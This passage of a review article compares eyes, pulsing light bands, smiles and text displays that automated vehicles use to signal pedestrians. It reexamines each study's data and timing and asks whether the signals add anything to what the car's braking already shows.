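Researchers disagree about whether learning solves the problem. One view is that people can learn what a band means, as they do with turn signals and other traffic signals. Holländer, in a doctoral thesis from Munich, recommends building familiarity through training, such as in driving schools or public schools. Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that people should understand a signal without training even if every manufacturer adopts the same one, because people under stress tend to fall back on their first habits. If a lit lamp on an approaching car at first suggests "keep clear" to someone, they may return to that reading when a car appears suddenly. The Leeds experiment cannot settle this, because its participants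 were calm and knew that no car could hurt them.

### Showing the pedestrian that the car has seen them

The pulsing band is an intention band, because it shows what the car will do. Designers can also build a perception band, which lights only a short segment level with the pedestrian to show that the car has detected them.

A perception band has a short lit segment that follows a pedestrian as a pair of eyes would. Like eyes, it leaves the pedestrian to infer that the car will stop. But the pedestrian must also work out that the segment represents them, while a look needs no explanation.

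*Go Ahead, Please!* (Loew et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of band on a real road on the premises of the Technical University of Munich, with other traffic present. The researchers used a Wizard-of-Oz BMW i3s and told the 30 participants, most of them students, that the study was testing the accuracy of GPS tracking. The participants walked a set route and repeatedly met the car, which approached at 20 km/h and always stopped. In each encounter the car showed a slowly pulsing intention band, a perception band that followed the participant, the intention band combined with a signal lamp in the windscreen aimed at the participant to mean "I saw you", or no signal.

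| Signal | Mean time until the participant started to cross | Named as most understandable | Named as least understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention band | 1.41 s | 13 people | 6 people |
| Intention band with signal lamp | 1.54 s | 3 people | 11 people |
| Perception band | 1.71 s | 13 people | 10 people |
| No signal | 2.30 s | not asked | not asked |

People crossed significantly earlier with the intention band, or with the band and lamp together, than with no signal. With the perception band they crossed 0.59 seconds earlier than with no signal, but this difference was not significant. The differences between the three signals were not significant either, so the experiment does not show that people cross earlier with an intention band than with a perception band. The signal lamp added no measurable benefit. Only 13 people mentioned noticing it, and three took it for a camera.

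The interviews showed sharper differences. Eight people liked the perception band because it showed that the car had detected where they were. Others missed it or found it ambiguous, and some described it as a small green bar. People liked the intention band mostly because it was large and hard to miss. When asked why they had felt informed about what the car would do next, 16 people mentioned its braking and 11 mentioned the signals.

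The timings deserve some caution. Loew and colleagues report that the car began to brake 7 metres from the participant and stopped 4 metres away. At 20 km/h that would take only about a second, so on average people set off after the car had stopped, even with the fastest signal. If so, the band shortened their hesitation in front of a stationary car. But such braking would be very hard, and the car reportedly used energy-recovery braking, so the real distances may have been longer. The car also yielded in every trial. The crossing-time statistics correspond to 23 complete sets of data, and the researchers had to discard one of their two crossing places.

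Other results suggest that signalling detection is of little use alone and more useful alongside other signals. Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, asked what people want from a car that already shows that it is driving itself. Participants considered information about what the car had perceived an "obvious gimmick", while information about its intention brought improvements.

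Dey, Holländer and colleagues (2020), in *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians*, found more use for a windscreen signal by adding it later in the approach. They showed 24 people videos of a car slowing from 50 km/h to a stop. A band on the bumper began to pulse when the car was 60 metres away, about a second before it braked. In one version, a segment of the windscreen also lit up at 25 metres, where earlier eye-tracking had found that people shift their gaze to the windscreen, and the lit segment followed the pedestrian's position. In another version, a progress bar on the windscreen filled up as the car came to a halt.

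Participants understood the car better and decided faster when a windscreen display accompanied the light band, and the segment that followed the participants worked better than the progress bar. The videos without any signal always came first, so practice may explain part of the advantage over no signal. The three versions with signals came in random order, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

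Tests of eye displays have mostly left out the case in which the car has seen the pedestrian but is not going to stop. Joisten and colleagues included it in their experiment. In their non-yielding trials, the segment of the light band nearest the participant lit up to show that the car had detected them, but did not pulse, and the car drove past at 20 km/h. Participants who saw this message did not hold the "safe to cross" button for longer than the group whose car showed only that it was driving itself, as they would have if they had taken being detected to mean that the car would give way. Their scores in the three sessions were 0.49, 0.45 and 0.48, compared with 0.48, 0.50 and 0.51 in the other group. In both groups, nobody felt safe once the car was within 10 metres.

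This is weak evidence in favor of perception bands, because the participants had just been taught that a lit segment without a pulse did not mean yielding, and the car they were watching clearly kept its speed. A pedestrian who has never seen the code might still step out in front of a car that has only detected them, particularly if it is slowing for another reason.

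## Which works better, eyes or a light band?

The evidence so far does not clearly favor eyes or a light band, and plain words or familiar symbols tend to work better than both. Researchers have seldom tested eyes and a light band under the same conditions. Most existing comparisons use a smile instead of eyes or another kind of light instead of a pulsing band, or they change several other features at once. A clean comparison would use one car that always brakes the same way, start either signal at the same moment, and include trials in which the car drives on.

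### Eyes and a light strip on the same car

In 2026, Gui and colleagues tested a self-driving car with eyes and with a light strip, and all 20 participants encountered both. The strip shone green when the car was going to stop and red when it was not, and the researchers meant the green as an instruction to cross. The strip therefore resembled a traffic light more than it did the pulsing cyan band.

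Participants started 3.2 metres back from the road, where they could not yet see the car. They walked forward on a cue and crossed when they judged it safe. Everyone had to cross eventually, before or after the car had passed, so the researchers compared the displays by when people set off, since they could not count decisions not to cross.

The interviews do not show which display works better, because the differences among the 20 participants were too small to be meaningful. Two people thought the eyes showed the direction of travel, and three were unsure whether the green light was for them or for the car. Three preferred the strip because it was more direct, and two preferred the eyes because they conveyed more emotion. Strong sunlight could also wash out the strip and confuse people.

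Gui and colleagues then gave the same task to 20 AI personas. Each was a copy of GPT-4.1, a language model that can also interpret images, with a profile based on one participant's questionnaire. For every second of the approach, the model received a short video clip and chose whether to step forward, stop or step back.

The personas set off after 5.25 seconds on average and the people after 5.07, but the people's times varied much more (standard deviation 1.67 seconds, compared with 0.72). Personas and people clearly differed in only one of the six combinations of display and car behaviour, when the car stopped and looked at the pedestrian (p = 0.002), so the personas were a poor substitute for people in the condition that matters most for judging eyes.

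The personas also behaved oddly with the light strip, hesitating more when the car was stopping than when it was driving on. In interviews, none of them took the eyes to indicate a direction or wondered whom the green light was meant for, so a designer who tested only personas would have missed both misreadings.

The study's overall test of the displays combined data from people and personas, so it can't show whether eyes or lights made people cross sooner. Only a comparison of the 20 people alone could show that, and it would be too small to detect a modest difference.

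The Nottingham test by Large and colleagues doesn't show whether eyes or a light band work better either, because the smiling face had a caption and the abstract eye on a strip of lamps did not.

### Smiles compared with lights

Three other experiments compared lights with a smile. A smile and a pulsing band both signal that the vehicle intends to yield, whereas eyes mainly signal that it has detected the pedestrian. Comparing a band with a smile is therefore a fairer test of human-like against abstract designs than comparing it with eyes, but the results for smiles may not apply to eyes.

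One of them is a headset experiment from 2019, which Cumbal and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own key-press task. Twenty-eight people living in Germany, with an average age of 25, stood beside a virtual two-lane street and held a button for as long as crossing felt safe. Cars approached at 50 km/h, and about one in seven or eight yielded, braking from 35 metres away and stopping 7.5 metres short. The car had one of four displays or none:

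- a smiley
- a bar of light that ran from left to right about every half second
- "front brake lights" that changed from green to cyan when the car was going to yield
- the word WALK

After the experiment, participants looked at pictures of each display in its yielding and non-yielding states and said whether they would feel safe to cross.

| Display | Share of a yielding car's approach and stop that felt safe | "Yes" to the picture of a yielding car | "Yes" to the picture of a non-yielding car |
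|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | 74.8% | 22 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Moving light bar | 74.4% | 17 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Front brake lights | 74.0% | 18 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| WALK | 76.2% | 27 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| No display | 65.3% | 3 of 28 (one picture for both states) | |

While the cars were moving, the smiley and the light bar were practically equal. They differed by 0.4 percentage points, or about 0.03 of the 8.4 seconds measured, and no two of the four displays differed significantly. They also did not differ when the car kept going, with people holding the button for 16.8% of the time with the smiley and 16.7% with the light bar.

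In still pictures, the smiley seems to work better than the light bar for telling yielding from non-yielding cars, with a calculated d' of about 2.6 compared with 1.3. WALK scores 3.6. But a still picture cannot show the light bar's movement, which distinguished a yielding car, while a smile loses much less in a photograph.

People also had to learn what the smiley meant. On the first encounter, they felt safe for significantly longer with WALK than with any other display or with none. Over nine encounters, the smiley, the light bar and the brake lights all improved significantly, while WALK hardly changed because it had worked from the start. This counts against the common argument that people understand human-like signals without practice. A smile on a car could mean that the car is yielding, or it could just be a friendly expression.

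When the display changed mattered much more than what it looked like. People felt safe for 79.3% of the period when it changed with the car 50 metres away, before braking, for 75.8% when it changed as braking began, and for 69.5% when it changed with the car 20 metres away. The gap between the earliest and latest changes was 9.8 percentage points, compared with only 2.2 between the best and worst displays. If the eyes start even slightly earlier than the band in an experiment, a difference in results could therefore easily come from the timing rather than the design.

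Researchers in Shenyang compared a flashing smiley with a flashing light band and four other signals in *A Video-Based, Eye-Tracking Study to Investigate the Effect of eHMI Modalities* (2022). The others were a sweeping light bar, a sweeping arrow, a sweeping pedestrian icon and the Chinese word for "waiting". The researchers showed 62 people videos of a car with one of these signals in cyan on its grille, windscreen or roof. Participants pressed a key when they felt safe to cross and rated how clear the car's message was from 1 to 9.

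The smiley and the light band were in the same middle group for clarity. People rated both clearer than the sweeping bar or no signal, which scored around 5, but less clear than the word, the icon and the arrow. Neither the smiley nor the band led to significantly faster decisions than no signal, while the word, the icon and the arrow all did.

The signals had a good chance to work because they appeared only on cars that were going to yield, so anyone who had worked this out only had to notice a light. But people saw each kind of signal just three times, so they had little opportunity to learn. They also tended to wait for the car to stop, which it did 9.5 seconds after it appeared. The average key press came after 9.3 seconds for men and 9.7 for women.

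The comparison between cars with and without signals is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because each person saw only one yielding car without a signal. That left 54 usable responses, compared with 974 for cars with signals, so a small benefit from the smiley or the band could have gone undetected. The comparison between the smiley and the band is more reliable because each has far more data.

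The Shenyang team's eye-tracking results suggest why pedestrians were slower with abstract lights. People looked at the light band for a total of 2.46 seconds and at the word for 1.84. They looked longest at the sweeping bar, about 3 seconds, although it was among the least clear signals. The team interprets the long looks as a sign that people struggled to understand it. A signal that attracts a lot of attention may therefore be confusing, so longer looks at a car with eyes don't necessarily mean that the eyes are clear.

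In the last and smallest of the three studies, *Comparing State-of-the-Art and Emerging Augmented Reality Interfaces* (Pratticò, Lamberti and colleagues, 2021), 12 people crossed a virtual street in front of cars with different signals, after a short video had explained each one. In one condition, a yellow line on the front of the car bent into a smile when the car was going to yield. In another, a light panel on the front was paired with a pattern on the road that turned into a green zebra crossing.

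| Measure | No signal | Smile | Light panel and road projection | Smile against panel and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 27.0 | 37.3 | 34.3 | p = 0.74 |
| Perceived safety | 2.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | p = 0.66 |
| Felt the need to wait until the car had stopped | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | p = 0.04 |

Both signals improved trust and perceived safety compared with no signal, and they did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. This doesn't show that they are equal, because with 12 people a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Participants always saw the car without a signal first, which may have made it look worse.

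The smile's advantage on the waiting rating is uncertain. Pratticò and colleagues compared every pair of six conditions on five such ratings, a total of 75 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about four p-values below 0.05. They also report a standard deviation of 0.0 for the mean rating of 3.1, which is impossible if people answered in whole numbers.

### A bus with eyes and a band together

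In the largest recent comparison, Cumbal and colleagues grouped eyes with a pulsing light band. They wanted to know whether members of the public could design a better signal than researchers had. They first recruited 67 people in Europe through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks.

The recruits worked in four rounds of 26, 19, 15 and 7 people. Each looked at a branching chart of earlier ideas with an expert's comments, thought about a crowded place without traffic lights, then drew a signal and explained it. In the last three rounds, the researchers stopped recruiting once new sketches added little. The more imaginative ideas included a robot driver that gets out of the bus to reassure people, Bluetooth warnings, barriers that swing out, and ground that vibrates at crossings.

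Hardly anyone drew eyes, but this is weak evidence that people don't want them. The chart of ideas participants worked from started with text, lights, projections and sound, and it didn't include eyes until a participant proposed them in the third round. 42% of participants said they relied mainly on the starting ideas. Cumbal and colleagues still take the rarity of eyes as one reason for designers to limit human-like features.

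Cumbal and colleagues made two designs from the sketches. The "popular" design combined the most frequent requests: a band around the bus that turned green, a pedestrian icon and a projected zebra crossing. The "innovative" design combined novel ideas that the expert had rated highly: a green band, a beam that turned towards the pedestrian and an arrow on the road. The expert was one of the researchers, and the ratings agreed only weakly with those of two outside experts (correlations of 0.11 and 0.23). One outsider's ratings would have put eye-like features into the innovative design, so that eyes represented the public's ideas instead of the researchers' benchmark.

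The benchmark combined two existing designs, eyes and a cyan light band. The eyes were circles that blinked and moved towards the pedestrian on an all-round display, with a small icon and a count of the people detected. The band followed the usual code, pulsing 0.8 times a second when the bus was going to yield.

Another group of participants then watched a video of the bus with each design and pressed a key when they felt safe to cross.

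| Comparison | Response time | User-experience rating |
|---|---|---|
| Popular design against eyes and band | Popular faster by 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.020) | Popular better by 1.23 |
| Innovative design against eyes and band | No significant difference | Innovative better by 0.97 |
| Popular against innovative design | No significant difference | Popular better by 0.26 |

The evidence that the popular design and the benchmark differ in speed is modest. Cumbal and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 3.93, which means their data are about four times as likely if the two differ as if they don't. The gap in ratings is far too large to be due to chance.

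#### How many people the response times cover

Cumbal and colleagues kept 118 of 131 participants, but their response-time statistics imply only 109. With three designs and n participants, the second number in their F test should be 2 × (n − 1). They report 216, so n = 109, and the 108 in their t test gives the same result. They don't explain the difference.

A likely explanation is that nine people missed exactly one key press. Cumbal and colleagues removed only those who missed two or more, but this kind of analysis needs a time from every participant for all three designs. If so, it matters which video the nine let pass without pressing. Someone who never felt safe in front of the eyes and band would have been strong evidence against that design, so leaving such people out would make the benchmark look better than it was.

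#### When the signals appeared

The bus was travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, when it began to brake 20 metres away. If it braked evenly, its deceleration was

a = v² / 2d = 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s²

and it stopped after 10 / 2.5 = 4 seconds. With s metres left to the stopping point, the speed is √(2as), and the time since braking began is (10 − √(2as)) / a. This gives the moments at which the signals changed, if the distances run from the stopping point:

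| Time after braking began | Distance left | Speed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 36 km/h | Nothing |
| 0.4 s | 16 m | 32 km/h | The eyes turned, the pedestrian icon appeared, or the beam turned |
| 2.0 s | 5 m | 18 km/h | The cyan band began to pulse, or the other bands turned green |
| 4.0 s | 0 m | 0 km/h | The bus stood still |

If the distances were measured from the pedestrian instead, and the bus stopped 2 metres short of the pedestrian, the signals changed 0.4 and 2.1 seconds after braking began, so the choice of reference point makes little difference.

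No band showed that the bus would yield until the bus had lost half its speed and covered three quarters of its braking distance. People who had already decided from the braking could not have been responding to the band. In the 1.6 seconds before the yielding signal, the designs differed only in how they showed that the bus had detected the pedestrian. The differences between the designs would probably have been larger if the yielding signals had started with the braking.

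The pulsing band may also have been at a disadvantage because its signal takes longer to recognize. A change from cyan to green is visible at once, but a band that pulses 0.8 times a second takes 0.63 seconds to fade from brightest to dimmest. A viewer may therefore be unable to tell it from a steady band until about 2.6 seconds after braking began. That delay is longer than the popular design's lead, unless response times had a standard deviation of more than 2.7 seconds. The slow pulse could account for the entire lead, and a designer could change the pulse without giving up the band or the eyes.

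The popular and innovative designs also added a third signal, the zebra crossing or the arrow, while the benchmark stayed as it was.

#### What made the difference

Cumbal and colleagues attribute the faster responses mainly to the pedestrian icon, which appeared at 16 metres. But their plot of key presses over time shows the popular design pulling ahead at 5 metres, when its band turned green. With the innovative design, presses rose sharply when the arrow appeared. The experiment never tested these features separately, so any of them could have helped.

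The same problem affects the conclusion about eyes, because participants saw the eyes and the cyan band only together. The published complaint about the benchmark concerned its "blue lights", so the band may have worsened the impression the eyes made, or the eyes may have added nothing to an unclear band. The comparison does show that a bus with familiar symbols and green light made a much better impression than one with moving circles and a pulsing cyan band, at least on people who had received no explanation.

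### Why the separate results cannot be combined

A meta-analysis could also compare the average effects of eyes and light bands across all the experiments. Tran and colleagues considered one for their 2026 review but decided against it because researchers used the same label for different measurements, worked in settings from virtual reality to real roads, and often did not report effect sizes.

Comparing two of the earlier experiments directly would be misleading. In a 2017 virtual reality experiment in Tokyo, Chang and colleagues found that eyes cut the average decision time from 2.32 to 2.03 seconds. On a real road in Munich, Loew and colleagues (2022) found that a pulsing band cut the average time before people started to cross from 2.30 to 1.41 seconds. The average times without a signal were almost identical, and the band saved about three times as much time as the eyes, but the experiments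 differed in more than the signal. The Tokyo participants were deciding about a virtual car, while the Munich participants were walking up to a real car that always yielded and had probably stopped before most of them set off. These differences might explain the whole gap between the two results.

Gui and colleagues state that human-like external displays do not significantly increase trust, citing a 2025 meta-analysis by Arabian and colleagues on human-like design and trust in automated vehicles. They also cite research in which people tended to either strongly like or strongly dislike such displays. If so, eyes and a light band can get similar average scores even though some pedestrians find the eyes reassuring and others feel watched.

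## Does a signal add anything to what braking already shows?

Pedestrians can see an automated vehicle slow down, so a signal helps only if it tells them something before the braking does or makes them surer of what they have already seen. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. De Winter and Dodou (2022) review the arguments on both sides in *Gimmick or necessity?* The main argument for signals is that driverless cars leave a gap in the social interaction between road users, which signals could fill. Sceptics reply that the gap is small, because drivers seldom signal to pedestrians today and most people decide whether to cross based on the car's movement.

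Some sceptics also propose designing the braking so that pedestrians can read it, and they have evidence that this works. *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Risto and colleagues (2017) in which people felt safer when a car began to slow early and kept slowing. In simulator work by Dietrich and colleagues (2020), people started crossing sooner in front of a car that braked defensively. Pedestrians already know what braking means, whereas they have to learn what a light band means. Unlike braking, a lamp can also light up on a car that isn't slowing down.

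The braking people prefer is hard to notice. In the headset experiment by Fuest and colleagues (2020), people preferred a car that began to brake 25 metres away to one that began at 16 metres, but they took longer to recognise that it was yielding. Ackermann and colleagues (2019) found that people notice hard braking sooner than gentle braking. Gentle braking is also more comfortable for passengers, so carmakers have good reason to choose it even though pedestrians are slower to notice it.

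The main question in the dispute is therefore how long a pedestrian needs to notice that a car is stopping. A signal that starts with the braking can save at most that much time. One that starts earlier can save more, but until the braking begins, pedestrians have only the signal to rely on.

### A light band on a van that brakes early or late

Lau and colleagues tested whether a light signal adds anything to what braking already shows, using a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle on a closed track in Braunschweig. The vehicle, an electric van with darkened front windows, approached 43 participants one at a time at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 metres short of them. It braked either gently from 27.5 metres away (1.73 m/s²) or harder from 20 metres (2.77 m/s²). A cyan band under the windscreen was off, glowed steadily as a marker lamp, or began to pulse when the van was 27.5 metres away. In the harder-braking condition,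 the pulsing started 0.9 seconds before the van slowed.

On average, people started to cross 1.52 seconds after the van began to brake if the band pulsed, 2.50 seconds if it was off and 2.66 seconds if it glowed steadily. They started significantly sooner with the pulsing band than in the other two conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other.

People also seemed to set off a second sooner when the van braked late (1.71 seconds, against 2.75), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Most of this difference arises because the researchers timed each crossing from the start of braking, which came 0.9 seconds later in the late condition. The table instead times both conditions from when the van passed the 27.5-metre mark, and adds the speed the van would have had when the average participant set off. The figures for the steady band are calculated from the published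 averages.

| Band | Early, gentle braking | Late, harder braking |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.1 s, van at 11 km/h | 2.8 s, van at 11 km/h |
| Steady | 3.2 s, van at 10 km/h | 3.0 s, van at 9 km/h |
| Pulsing | 2.0 s, van at 18 km/h | 2.0 s, van at 19 km/h |

Without a signal, people waited in both braking conditions until the van had slowed to about 11 km/h. With the pulsing band, they set off two seconds after the pulsing began, regardless of how the van braked. One pulse took 1.5 seconds, so two seconds was about long enough to see that the band was pulsing and react. People seem to have timed their crossing by the band rather than the braking. Seven of the 43 started to cross before the late braking began.

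The band saved 1.1 seconds with gentle braking and 0.9 seconds with harder braking. The larger gain with gentle braking is consistent with signals mattering most when braking is hard to see, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29 for the interaction).

Several features of the experiment favoured the band. The researchers explained and demonstrated it beforehand and let participants practise. They asked participants to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was going to yield, which encouraged them to act on the earliest clue. Participants wore ear muffs to block the sound of the electric motor slowing the van, a cue that pedestrians on a street would have. The band was always off in the two non-yielding trials, which the researchers had announced in advance, so participants never saw a lit band on a van that drove on. A gain of about a second is therefore probably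 near the upper end of what a band can achieve at this speed.

An earlier real-car experiment by Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2020) varied the braking more widely. According to Lau and colleagues, the car braked gently over 40 metres, braked hard at the last moment, or braked hard early and then rolled slowly to its stopping point. The braking rates imply a starting speed of about 50 km/h. Participants felt safer with a pulsing band than with none, and were more willing to cross when the band came with gentle or early braking than when the car braked aggressively or not at all. They reported their willingness to cross but did not cross, so the experiment cannot show how much time the band would have saved.

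In an earlier online study, *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022), three of the Braunschweig researchers asked 149 people to judge a smaller and a larger automated vehicle in a space shared by vehicles and pedestrians. The vehicle either yielded or drove on, and a light band around its body was off, steady or pulsing. People were more willing to cross in front of the smaller vehicle, so pedestrians respond to a vehicle's size as well as its movement.

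With the smaller vehicle, the pulsing band raised willingness to cross by almost the same amount whether or not the vehicle yielded. If people had used the band to help interpret the braking, its effect should have been smaller when the vehicle did not brake. They seem instead to have treated the band as a separate reason to cross.

### When the car's movement is hard to read

A signal should add most where a vehicle's movement leaves pedestrians unsure what it will do. Schneemann and Gohl (2016) found that pedestrians in a 30 km/h zone looked for eye contact with drivers, whereas in a 50 km/h zone they based their decisions on what the vehicle was doing. At low speeds a car's speed changes only a little, and a car that is creeping forward may be about to stop or go.

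Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, tested such a case in the walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds. Their 38 participants, aged 22 to 58, stood at a virtual crossroads of two single-lane streets. A car came from their right or from the road opposite and always stopped at the line before the junction. If it was going to yield, it then crept forward for four seconds at 1.5 or 3 mph and stopped again to let the participant cross. Otherwise it drove on past the participant. In half of the yielding trials, a cyan band around the windscreen began to pulse as the car started to creep, and participants were not told what the band meant.

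Creeping is meant to show that a car is giving way, but at first it looks much like setting off. A car that was not yielding accelerated at 0.89 m/s², so it took about 1.5 seconds to exceed 3 mph. During that time, participants could hardly have told from speed alone whether a car coming from the right was yielding. Those who had worked out what the light band meant could tell at once.

On average, participants started to cross 7.21 seconds into the trial with the band and 7.81 seconds without it. In half of the trials the participant stood at a zebra crossing, and there the band had no significant effect. If it had none at all, participants in the other trials would have started about 1.2 seconds earlier with the band. Without a zebra crossing, the band also led more people to cross while the car was still creeping.

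The zebra crossing made a much bigger difference than the band. When cars yielded, people set off after 6.08 seconds with a zebra crossing and 8.93 seconds without one. When cars were not going to yield, people started to cross while the car was still slowing for the junction in 33% of trials with a zebra crossing and 11% without. People were already willing to cross because of the road markings, so the band had little further effect.

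The band helped only some participants. Afterwards, 18 said it had influenced them and 19 said it had not. Those 18 crossed significantly earlier when the band was lit, while it made no significant difference for the others. Twelve of the 18 had understood that the car was yielding or that it was safe to cross. Ten of the 31 people interviewed had no idea what the band meant.

A car can also slow down for a reason that has nothing to do with the pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues studied this problem in a 2024 headset experiment. Two cars waited at a red light 34 metres beyond the participant, and another car approached at 30 mph. It began to brake when it was 40 metres away, either to stop 3 metres short of the participant or to join the queue at the light.

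These two cars are hard to tell apart at first. The yielding car braked at 2.43 m/s² and the other at 1.52 m/s². After one second, they had slowed to 39.5 km/h and 42.8 km/h, and their positions differed by less than half a metre. After two seconds, their speeds differed by about 6.5 km/h, and the yielding car was 18 metres from the participant while the other was 16 metres away.

Even so, people could partly tell the difference from the car's movement. With no signal, they crossed while the car was between 39 and 6 metres away in 21% of trials when it was yielding and in 11% when it was joining the queue. With a pulsing band, the figures were 21% and 7%, which were not significantly different from the no-signal condition. The drop from 11% to 7% is about seven trials out of 174. Flashing headlights increased crossings both when the car was yielding and when it was joining the queue.

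This experiment doesn't quite test whether a band helps when a car's intention is unclear, although the result is often taken to show that it adds nothing. The signal came on whenever the car braked, including when it was braking for the queue, so pedestrians could not have used it to find out why the car was slowing. A band that lit up only when the car was yielding would have given them the information they lacked. The experiment does show that seeing a novel light on a braking car doesn't by itself make people cross sooner.

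### When people have already decided

Some experiments have found no benefit from a signal. In Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023), *Pedestrians' perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*, 24 employees of a carmaker's research centre encountered an automated Jeep on a test track in Orbassano, Italy. A computer controlled the car, with a safety driver on board, which matters for a study of braking because a hidden human driver may brake slightly differently.

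The car approached at no more than about 13 km/h. When it was roughly 10, 15 or 20 metres away, the participant stepped forward, turned to face it and raised an arm when they felt safe to cross. In other trials, participants raised an arm when they noticed the car braking. A light band under the windscreen was off, pulsed as a whole, or lit only a segment that followed the person. The researchers had not told participants what the light patterns meant.

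At all three distances, neither kind of band affected when people felt safe to cross or when they noticed the braking. Ratings of safety and confidence did not change either. They averaged between 8.75 and 9.4 out of 10 in every condition, including the one with no light, so they had little room to improve.

At 13 km/h a car takes about 5.5 seconds to cover 20 metres, long enough to cross a single lane at a normal walk. Most participants who first saw the car at that distance were ready to cross before it began to brake. Their decision didn't depend on whether it would stop, so a signal about stopping could hardly change it. The result is good evidence that a light band is of little use when the car is very slow and the gap is clear, but it provides little evidence about cars travelling at 30 or 50 km/h.

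Many participants misunderstood the signal here too. The researchers meant the fully pulsing band to communicate the car's intention, but 13 of the 24 participants thought it meant that the car had detected them. Only five linked it to braking and four to a safe crossing.

Words and pictures did no better in a Californian experiment by Wang, Motamedi and colleagues (2019), *Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians*. They fitted a panel to the roof of a car whose driver was hidden in a seat costume. The panel showed words such as "Stopping", the hand and walking figure used on American pedestrian signals, or animated eyes that opened to show that the car had noticed the pedestrian. Ten people stood at three crossings and pressed a key when they would have crossed.

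Average decision times ranged from 9.06 seconds with an ordinary car to 11.16 seconds with the animated eyes, but the differences between the five conditions were not significant. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a large difference. The study's timeline is more informative. The panel changed to its stopping message when the car was 47 metres away, but the car didn't begin to brake until it was 22 metres away. At 15 mph, the message came nearly four seconds before the braking.

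Participants hardly used this head start. If the car kept to its planned speed, the average participant pressed the key about three to five seconds after braking began, when the car had slowed to between 13 and 5 km/h. Participants in Braunschweig who saw no signal also waited until the van had slowed to about 11 km/h. Most participants in California named the car's speed as an important clue, often together with the display. They may have read the message and then waited for the braking to confirm it.

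Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2016), who mounted a display on a van. It showed a walk or don't-walk symbol, the van's speed, or nothing, and the three versions did not differ significantly in their effect. Only 12% of participants said the display had influenced their decision. Participants mainly relied on how far away the van was.

### Making the braking easier to notice

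A designer could also accept that movement is the main cue and make it stronger. For example, Dey and colleagues tested a hum in 2024 whose pitch fell faster when the car braked harder, so people could hear the braking as well as see it. They also tested a bell that rang 0.75 times a second while the car was yielding, which made it an audible version of the pulsing light band.

Adding a sound to the light band made no measurable difference to how soon people understood that the car was yielding, though the researchers had expected it to help. Any one signal still worked better than braking alone, and some people found the combinations overwhelming.

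Supporters of signals can point out that adding a single signal in this video experiment improved on braking alone, even though braking is supposed to be enough. Sceptics can answer that a hum tied to the car's speed worked as well as a light with its own code, which suggests that people needed a clearer indication of the braking rather than a new message. The videos may also have exaggerated the need for a signal, because braking is harder to judge on a screen than on a street.

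### Do simulators make signals look better than they are?

Martín Serrano and colleagues tested a light signal at a real crossing in Spain and in a virtual copy of it. When the car braked hard, the signal helped people cross earlier only in the virtual version. Experiments that varied both the car's movement and the signal do not show a general pattern of large gains in simulators and small gains with real cars.

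| Experiment | Setting | Had people learned the signal beforehand? | Gain from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, 2024 | Real van at 30 km/h, closed track | Yes | 1.0 s with a pulsing band |
| Horn and colleagues, 2023 | Real car at 13 km/h, closed track | No | None |
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Real car at 24 km/h, three crossings | Mostly words and familiar symbols | None |
| Madigan and colleagues, 2023 | Walk-in simulator, car creeping from a stop | No | 0.6 s averaged over all trials, but no significant effect at a zebra crossing |
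| Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024 | Headset, car braking from 48 km/h | No | None with a pulsing band |

The largest gain came from a test with a real van and one of the null results from a test with a headset, but what participants knew about the signal seems to matter at least as much as the setting. In the one experiment where people had learned the band's meaning beforehand, it saved a second. Where they had to work it out during the test, it saved no time or helped only some of them. The situation matters too, since Horn's participants had a long gap in front of a slow car, and the people at the Leeds zebra crossing believed they had priority.

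These five experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor is decisive. Another real-car test fits the pattern poorly. Loew and colleagues tested an intention band in Munich in 2022, and it cut the wait by 0.9 seconds among people who thought the study was about GPS tracking, though the car had probably already stopped when most of them set off.

None of the real-car experiments in the table measured people crossing in ordinary traffic. Participants in Orbassano raised an arm, and those in California pressed a key. The Braunschweig participants did walk across, but on an empty track, in front of a van they knew they were there to watch. A pedestrian who is also watching a cyclist and a second lane has less attention for how a vehicle is slowing down. That might make a bright signal more useful than these tests suggest, or pedestrians might not notice the signal at all.

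### Feeling safer without crossing sooner

In a real-car experiment that Lau and colleagues describe, Faas and colleagues (2020) had a car approach a four-way junction at 30 km/h, start to brake 25 metres from the participant and stop at 7 metres. People felt safer and trusted the car more when it had a light signal. They set off earliest with a band that also showed the car's intention and latest with no signal, but the differences in timing were not significant. The participants in California also rated the words and symbols well for safety and trust but did not decide any faster. However, they rated the displays against one another, not against a car without one.

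Supporters of signals see a benefit in these results, because a pedestrian who crosses at the same moment but with less worry is better off, and people who feel at ease around driverless cars may be more willing to accept them. They can add that a questionnaire may pick up a modest effect that is hard to detect in crossing times, which vary widely from person to person.

Sceptics give less weight to a feeling of safety that doesn't change what people do. Participants asked whether they felt safe just after seeing a car light up can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Perceived safety is also useful only if it rises when the car is stopping and stays low when it is not. In the 2022 online study, the pulsing band made people feel safer in both cases. Supporters can answer that the band was wrongly lit when the car was not stopping, an error a working car should avoid.

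The Braunschweig ratings do not fully fit either position. On a seven-point scale, people rated their safety while crossing at 6.01 with the pulsing band, 5.21 with no light and 4.99 with the steady band. The steady band, a marker lamp, did not make them feel safer, and they also rated the van's behaviour as less safe with it than with no light. Lau and colleagues suggest this was because participants who knew what the lights meant expected a pulse and did not see one.

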